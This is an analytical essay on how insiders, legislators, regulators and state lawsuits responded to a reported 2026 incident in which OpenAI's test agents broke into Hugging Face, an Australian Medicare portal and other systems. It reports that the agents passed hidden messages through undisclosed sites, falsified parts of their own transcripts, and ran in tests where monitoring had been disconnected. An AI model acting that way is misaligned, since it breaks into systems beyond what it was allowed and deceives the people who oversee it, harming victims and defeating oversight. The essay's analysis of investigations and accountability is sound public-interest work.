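The best evidence that the insiders influenced lawmakers is the timing. The Hugging Face breach had been public since July, but in August members of Congress responded mainly by asking questions and requesting hearings. In the week after Coxon and others spoke out, new bipartisan efforts began and older bills got renewed attention. Menin, who had no obvious reason to flatter Coxon, said that whistleblowers were "why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI". A resignation is also easier for the public to understand than a technical report, and a committee can invite the person who resigned to testify.

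But the lawmakers mostly gave other reasons. Hawley and Blumenthal cited the rogue agents in their letter. Hawley's investigation concerns the breach, and the August request for hearings came a month before Coxon resigned. Jay Obernolte introduced his frontier safety bill in June, before both the breach and the resignation. In September, the same week Coxon resigned, six research groups reported new information about the breach, finding that the agents had used at least ten other undisclosed sites to pass messages. Timing alone therefore cannot distinguish the influence of his resignation from that of their findings.

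The breach probably mattered more than the resignations. Hawley had supported AI legislation since 2023, but in 2026 he could accuse a company of something that had happened. Coxon and the others probably influenced when Congress paid attention, and they testified at a New York City Council hearing that the council might otherwise have filled with policy managers. Menin had announced her bills ten days before any of them testified, so their testimony cannot have inspired the bills, though it may help to pass them. Neither the breach nor the testimony had produced a new law in Congress or the council by the end of November.

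### Subpoenas, and laws, in 2027

The new majorities will find it much easier to compel evidence than to pass laws. Most House committee chairs can issue a subpoena alone, and the president can't veto it. A bill needs 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

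Sponsors can reintroduce any bills that expire with the old Congress. These are some of the main candidates:

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan | Require audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | Require developers to be able to shut systems down, and let the homeland security secretary order it |
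| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | Have the government test advanced systems before release |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley and Murphy | Let victims sue over hacking by AI agents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | Pause advanced development until Congress creates a federal AI safety agency |

Most of these bills have a Republican sponsor, which they will need to pass. Trahan may advance a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, will enter the House in January and wants federal protection for AI whistleblowers.

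Blumenthal could matter more to insiders than any of these bills. If he again chairs the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, he could subpoena the security records that nobody asked OpenAI for in 2024, even if the minority objected. Hawley will lose his chairmanship but could support Blumenthal from the minority.

Democrats disagree about which committee should do the work. Lieu privately proposed a select committee on AI, a temporary body with members from several permanent committees. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule one out, but some incoming committee chairs have since lobbied against it to protect their jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland backed a joint committee of both chambers and challenged Chuck Schumer for the party leadership. Schumer won on 1 December and has not said what he thinks of a joint committee.

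The chairs have an obvious interest in keeping their power, but they can also argue that permanent committees can already issue subpoenas and send bills to the floor. Waxman had both powers in a permanent subcommittee. A select committee has only the powers granted by the resolution that creates it, and often cannot write legislation. It could, however, hire technical staff and spend two years on one subject. Insiders would also know where to go, which Saunders told the Senate in 2024 they did not. House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions, but as an informal group, it cannot compel anyone to answer it.

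Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, faced questions in the autumn about its dealings with China, and the party's leaders promised to investigate both the company and the administration's decisions on chip exports. Those hearings will also compete with hearings about safety for scarce committee time.

### Closed briefings and public hearings

In 2023, when Schumer last led the majority, he organised nine closed "AI Insight Forums" at which senators met technology executives and other guests. The forums led to a report but no bill. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that the secrecy helped to defeat the legislation of that period, because the press and the public could not judge the executives' claims or see why a law was necessary. They want public hearings early in 2027. Both work at an organisation that promotes public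 participation in AI policy.

Their account of the cause is too simple, because Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations, and the public Senate hearing of September 2024 did not produce a law either. Their point about the record is stronger. The Senate never published a full account of the forums, so nobody can compare what an executive told senators in 2023 with what the company did afterwards. Waxman could make that comparison for the tobacco executives because they had testified publicly under oath.

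Sanders's briefing had the same weakness, although his speakers were critics of the industry. Closed meetings are still useful because a senator can admit to not understanding something, and an insider can describe a security flaw without revealing it to foreign spies. An employee who still works for the company may refuse to speak in any other setting.

A committee can take testimony both in private and in public. The Rogers Commission first heard about Thiokol's objections in a closed session and questioned the same engineers in public 15 days later. A committee could take a private deposition from an engineer who knows of an unfixed weakness in an AI company's security, give the company a month to fix it, and then question the engineer and the company in an open hearing.

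## Accident inquiries, regulators and lawsuits involving AI companies

The Rogers Commission could question Thiokol's engineers, first in private and then in public, because the president had appointed it to investigate the Challenger accident. No American body received a similar assignment when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody had died and no government programme had stopped, so the White House and Congress were under much less pressure to appoint a commission than Reagan had been. OpenAI investigated the breach itself and chose the outsiders who would help.

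### The two reports of August 2026

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and told the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. In a statement first published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was using the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of what the agents had done, and that two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, would assess the agents' behavior. OpenAI and METR published separate technical reports on 26 August.

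METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms on which two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice after they sent it draft reports that raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. They spent six days on its premises in all. They took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

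They had better evidence in one respect than the Rogers Commission, which had no recording of the call the night before the launch. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. But the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR checked.

But OpenAI set the inquiry's scope and the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators answered seven questions about what the agents had done and why. Earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problem were out of scope. Rogers spent most of his hearings on who had known of the danger, whom they had told and why the work had gone ahead, and METR's terms left little room for such questions.

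OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report to the company contained more than 100. METR wrote that, except where noted, the cuts hid nothing important to its conclusions. Unlike Rogers, who did not need future access to NASA, METR depends on good relations with AI companies. It acknowledged worrying that its report might discourage them from letting outsiders investigate the next incident. It said this had influenced some drafting and editing decisions, though it stood by its findings.

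OpenAI's staff answered the investigators' questions, but METR is a private organisation and cannot put anyone under oath or punish a false answer. There is no sign that any employee gave sworn evidence to either inquiry. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

METR has since called for deeper inquiries into such incidents, with investigators able to run the models involved, search the training data and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the copy of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted "NTSB-level access", required by law if companies refused. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates air crashes, can issue subpoenas, and airlines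 cannot choose which dates it examines.

### Anonymous insiders and a letter from 15 states

Insiders had already spoken to the press. In July, people familiar with OpenAI's model training told reporters that the company often ran several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. Press reports also described earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected.

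The attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states quoted these reports in a letter to Altman dated 3 August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told OpenAI to stop tests of this kind until it could show that it controlled them, to protect employees from retaliation for reporting unlawful or harmful activity, and to preserve its records, including any internal complaints about the safeguards on testing. The letter was not a court order, but the demand about records had the most force because a court can penalise a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit.

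Three weeks later, OpenAI conceded in a report that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The anonymous accounts had therefore been broadly right. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed the researcher who had been METR's main technical contact. OpenAI and the researcher disagree about why.

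At the end of its technical report, OpenAI promised stronger network controls for its research systems, more monitoring of its models' reasoning, changes to training and a central process for handling incidents. These may all be good measures, but nobody outside the company has ordered it to carry them out. Reagan, by contrast, directed NASA to act on the Rogers Commission's recommendations and gave it 30 days to say how. Neither August report had a policy effect as defined here.

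### An apology in Sydney

More became public in Australia, where one of OpenAI's agents had entered a private statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, on 18 June, eight days before the start of the period METR could examine. OpenAI said it discovered the breach only in August, so it probably did not choose METR's dates to hide it. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the breach later that month.

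A committee of the Australian parliament, already holding an inquiry into AI, questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer who had answered the American senators' letter in 2024. He began by apologising and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts. He also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and written to technical contacts, which was "not good enough".

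Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, a damaging admission for an executive. The policy manager OpenAI sent to the New York City Council the day before could say much less about the company's decisions, which suggests that a witness's seniority matters a good deal.

The committee heard only OpenAI's account of the weeks between August and 10 September. No employee who had handled the breach appeared, so nobody could say whether someone had argued for telling the Australian government sooner. The committee would also have struggled to compel those employees to testify, because an Australian parliamentary summons has little effect on a person who stays in California.

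Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitored models in training in real time, with an alarm for improper internet use. OpenAI had also promised to notify victims at once. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* provides some evidence for this, reporting that OpenAI had told the state government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The new controls had evidently not prevented that hack, but the warning came far faster than the one about Medicare. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

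The Australian government set up a task force, began reviewing whether the Medicare breach had broken the law, and considered making companies report such incidents. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. A reporting law would be a change in policy, but it would result more from the breach and the late email than from any insider.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Unlike METR, it has the legal power to demand documents and sworn testimony. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The investigation had begun in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

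Two weeks later the commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for marketing and privacy material, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. A source told Axios that the commission also planned to seek testimony from the companies' top executives. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites CBS as reporting that the commission planned to request information from METR. That information could be useful because METR's private report contains the material that OpenAI kept out of the published one.

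An employee who receives an FTC demand has to answer it even if she signed a secrecy agreement. The commission usually settles cases through a binding consent order, which typically lasts 20 years and exposes the company to penalties for each violation.

The commission's authority is not well suited to the breach, though, because it has to show that a company misled consumers or treated them unfairly, and the agents' victims were mostly organisations. That probably explains why it asked for marketing material along with the security records. If OpenAI advertised its testing as careful while staff were warning that it was not, the warnings would help to prove deception. The commission has not said whether it has found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force,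 which, in Engadget's view, was more interested in American leadership than in regulation. The investigation is confidential, so any insider evidence it collects may not become public unless the commission sues.

### What insiders swore in Musk v. OpenAI

The largest body of sworn insider evidence about an AI company comes from Elon Musk's private lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk helped found the company as a nonprofit and gave it $38 million in its early years. In 2024, after founding a competitor, xAI, he sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit.

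In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, offered the court a friend-of-the-court brief, which lets people outside a case give the judge arguments or information. They wrote that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit people, and that Altman had told staff in 2020 that this control was important for putting safety ahead of profit. They argued that removing it would betray the employees and donors who had relied on it. OpenAI had released most former staff from their non-disparagement terms a year earlier, which made the brief less risky to sign. But the signatories were not witnesses, so OpenAI's lawyers could not cross-examine them.

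The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and former board members testified. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the evidence included hundreds of pages of emails, messages and notes, including Brockman's diary. Sutskever had already given a deposition about the memos he sent the board in 2023, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that the company had had a "toxic culture of lying" and that the board could not trust the information it received.

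Musk's lawyer also confronted Altman with testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, that he said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Altman repeatedly replied that he had not seen the testimony, Engadget reported in *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

These witnesses had first-hand knowledge, and several had said little in public since 2023. Toner was still limiting her answers when she testified before a Senate subcommittee in 2024, and witnesses disclosed more in the private lawsuit than that hearing had obtained. But their evidence was mostly about Altman's honesty with colleagues, and only partly about whether the company's models were safe. Some of them had tried and failed to remove him. OpenAI's outside lawyers had concluded in 2024 that his conduct did not require his dismissal.

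The insiders' testimony did not decide the case, because a nine-person advisory jury found after about 90 minutes that Musk had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed his claims the same day. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that he planned to appeal. He had asked for about $150 billion, Altman's removal and a reversal of OpenAI's restructuring. The jurors made no finding on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so the testimony is neither proven nor refuted, but it is public and other plaintiffs can use it.

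### The attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

Musk had little chance of reversing OpenAI's restructuring, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California had already negotiated its terms and the judge was reluctant to undo the work of public officials. Attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit parent is registered in Delaware and based in California, so it needed both states to accept its plan.

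OpenAI's original plan, announced in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. In April 2025 a group of former employees and academics asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, to stop the plan. In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general's offices. The company had a reason to compromise quickly, because half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese firm SoftBank depended on OpenAI lifting the cap on investors' profits by early 2026.

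In October 2025 both states agreed not to oppose the new structure, which removed the cap. OpenAI accepted several conditions in return:

- the nonprofit would appoint the directors of the for-profit company and could remove them;
- on questions of safety and security, those directors would consider only OpenAI's mission and not the interests of shareholders;
- a safety committee of the nonprofit's board could require precautions, and could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it;
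- the committee's chairman would sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and could observe the company's board meetings;
- OpenAI would warn the attorneys general before significant changes to its governance.

OpenAI set up the safety committee voluntarily in May 2024. That September, the day before Saunders and Toner testified to the Senate, it promised to make the committee independent. The company could have withdrawn that promise, but the attorneys general turned it into a commitment to two states. This is the closest OpenAI's case came to a policy effect, but it is uncertain how much the insiders contributed. They publicly opposed the loss of nonprofit control, and OpenAI kept it. But many charities and academics also opposed the loss, and the attorneys general had their own legal duty to protect the charity's assets.

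The conditions focus on who may stop a release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so the committee's power to halt a release would not have prevented the attack, although the committee also oversees the company's safety practices. In September 2026, Bonta told TheWrap that his office was looking closely at OpenAI and Anthropic over safety.

### Florida's use of the insiders

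Two weeks after the Musk verdict, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued Altman personally. The attorney general's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of deceptive and unfair trade practices and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges that they sold ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it could harm people.

Much of the evidence about what they knew comes from insiders. The state quotes Sutskever's deposition, McCauley's testimony, Toner, Saunders and the Right to Warn letter. It also quotes a question Brockman asked himself in his diary in 2017: "Financially what will take me to $1B?" The state cites a New Yorker investigation, based on more than 100 interviews, which reported that OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power but gave it 1 to 2%, much of it on old machines. Kwon's 2024 letter to the senators had left open whether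 the team received the promised share.

The insiders' most useful evidence concerns GPT-4o, the model that OpenAI launched a day before a Google event in 2024. Florida alleges that the company compressed months of safety testing into one week and that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time. It also connects the model to particular people, including Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had long conversations with GPT-4o before he died by suicide. Evidence that OpenAI cut short the testing of a model a teenager was using comes much closer to showing that the company misled a parent in Florida than evidence that colleagues found Altman untruthful.

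A company's knowledge also affects the penalty. Florida can collect up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its trade practices law, meaning one in which the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a court counted each affected user as a separate violation, the total could be very large.

When it filed, however, Florida had taken most of these statements from news articles, podcasts and a transcript on a web forum. It made its allegations about them "upon information and belief", meaning it thought them true but did not claim direct knowledge. A newspaper's account of what an unnamed researcher said would prove little at trial. The state would have to find and depose the researchers, as Mississippi did with Wigand, and some of them may live in states where Florida would need a local court's help to subpoena them.

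### The suits of October 2026

On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All but Arizona had Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states accused the company of breaking consumer-protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged self-harm and violence.

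The states suing OpenAI also brought up the rogue agents. Idaho wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. Arkansas wants a court to restrict advanced testing and the development of self-improving models until more safeguards are in place, TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reported.

OpenAI replied that its protections for young users were ahead of those in many other AI products, and that it wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and the events behind the lawsuits may all have happened before then. That could weaken the case for an order to change the product, though it would not excuse past deception. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for children, found that some of the new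 protections did not work as intended.

The states can follow their recent success against Meta, which in August 2026 agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and to stronger safety measures for children on Facebook and Instagram. Frances Haugen, a former Meta product manager, helped to start that litigation. She copied thousands of pages of internal research and testified to a Senate subcommittee in October 2021. A group of attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram the next month, and forty-two attorneys general sued in 2023. Haugen had Meta's own studies of its young users, as the tobacco plaintiffs had the companies' memos. No insider is known to have given the states comparable studies from OpenAI, though discovery may produce some.

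The coalition against OpenAI is much smaller. Democrats won the attorney general's offices in Iowa and Kansas in November, according to Lau and colleagues, so new officials will take over two of the eight suits in January and could pursue, narrow or drop them.

### A loss the state can measure

Mississippi sued the tobacco companies over money it had already spent on sick smokers. None of the AI suits is based on comparable spending. The difference matters most for damages, and it depends on statistics that took decades to collect.

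Suppose a quarter of a state's Medicaid patients smoke, and treating a smoker costs $1,600 a year, compared with $1,000 for anyone else. For every 100 patients, the state pays $115,000 a year, of which $15,000, or 13%, is the extra cost of smoking. To calculate this, the state needs only the number of smokers and a reliable figure for the extra cost, adjusted for other differences between smokers and non-smokers.

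Nobody has a reliable figure for heavy users of a chatbot. Florida cites a four-week study in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and saw less of other people, but lonely people may simply use it more. Tobacco researchers had the same problem in the 1950s and resolved it by following very large groups of people for years. That is harder to do with ChatGPT, which has existed only since November 2022 and which its maker keeps changing.

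The states can sue over deception under consumer-protection law even if they have not paid for anyone's treatment. The Justice Department's racketeering case against the tobacco companies also focused on what they had told the public. Insiders are valuable in such cases because they can testify about what the company believed when it made its claims.

A chatbot-harm suit has other advantages over a catastrophe claim. It has identifiable victims who have already been injured, and the conversation leaves a transcript, so a jury can read what the product told the user. Smokers' families had no comparable record. The companies can still answer that the user made the choice, an argument that won cases for tobacco companies for 40 years. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT is not responsible for the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died, because it merely gave the gunman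 factual information, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026).

A claim like Idaho's about the collapse of civilisation involves no past loss. A court can order a company to stop conduct that threatens serious harm, but it normally requires proof that the harm is likely and fairly imminent. The insiders who fear a catastrophe disagree about its probability, and a judge would have no settled method for choosing between Turner's estimate of one in three and the answer of a company witness who said she did not know.

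The breaches by AI agents lie somewhere between the two. They have happened, and the victims can add up what they spent investigating them. Most of those losses fell on companies such as Hugging Face, which was working with OpenAI on its response, but some fell on governments. Australia has had to review its computer systems after the Medicare breach, and Engadget reported that one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide.

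Federal hacking law lets the victim of an intrusion recover the cost of responding if that cost reaches $5,000 within a year. But the law covers only intentional access, and a company would argue that it never intended what its agents did. A state that overcame this objection might recover very little money, but it would be suing over its own loss and would have the right to question the company's engineers under oath about whether anyone had warned that the agents could escape.
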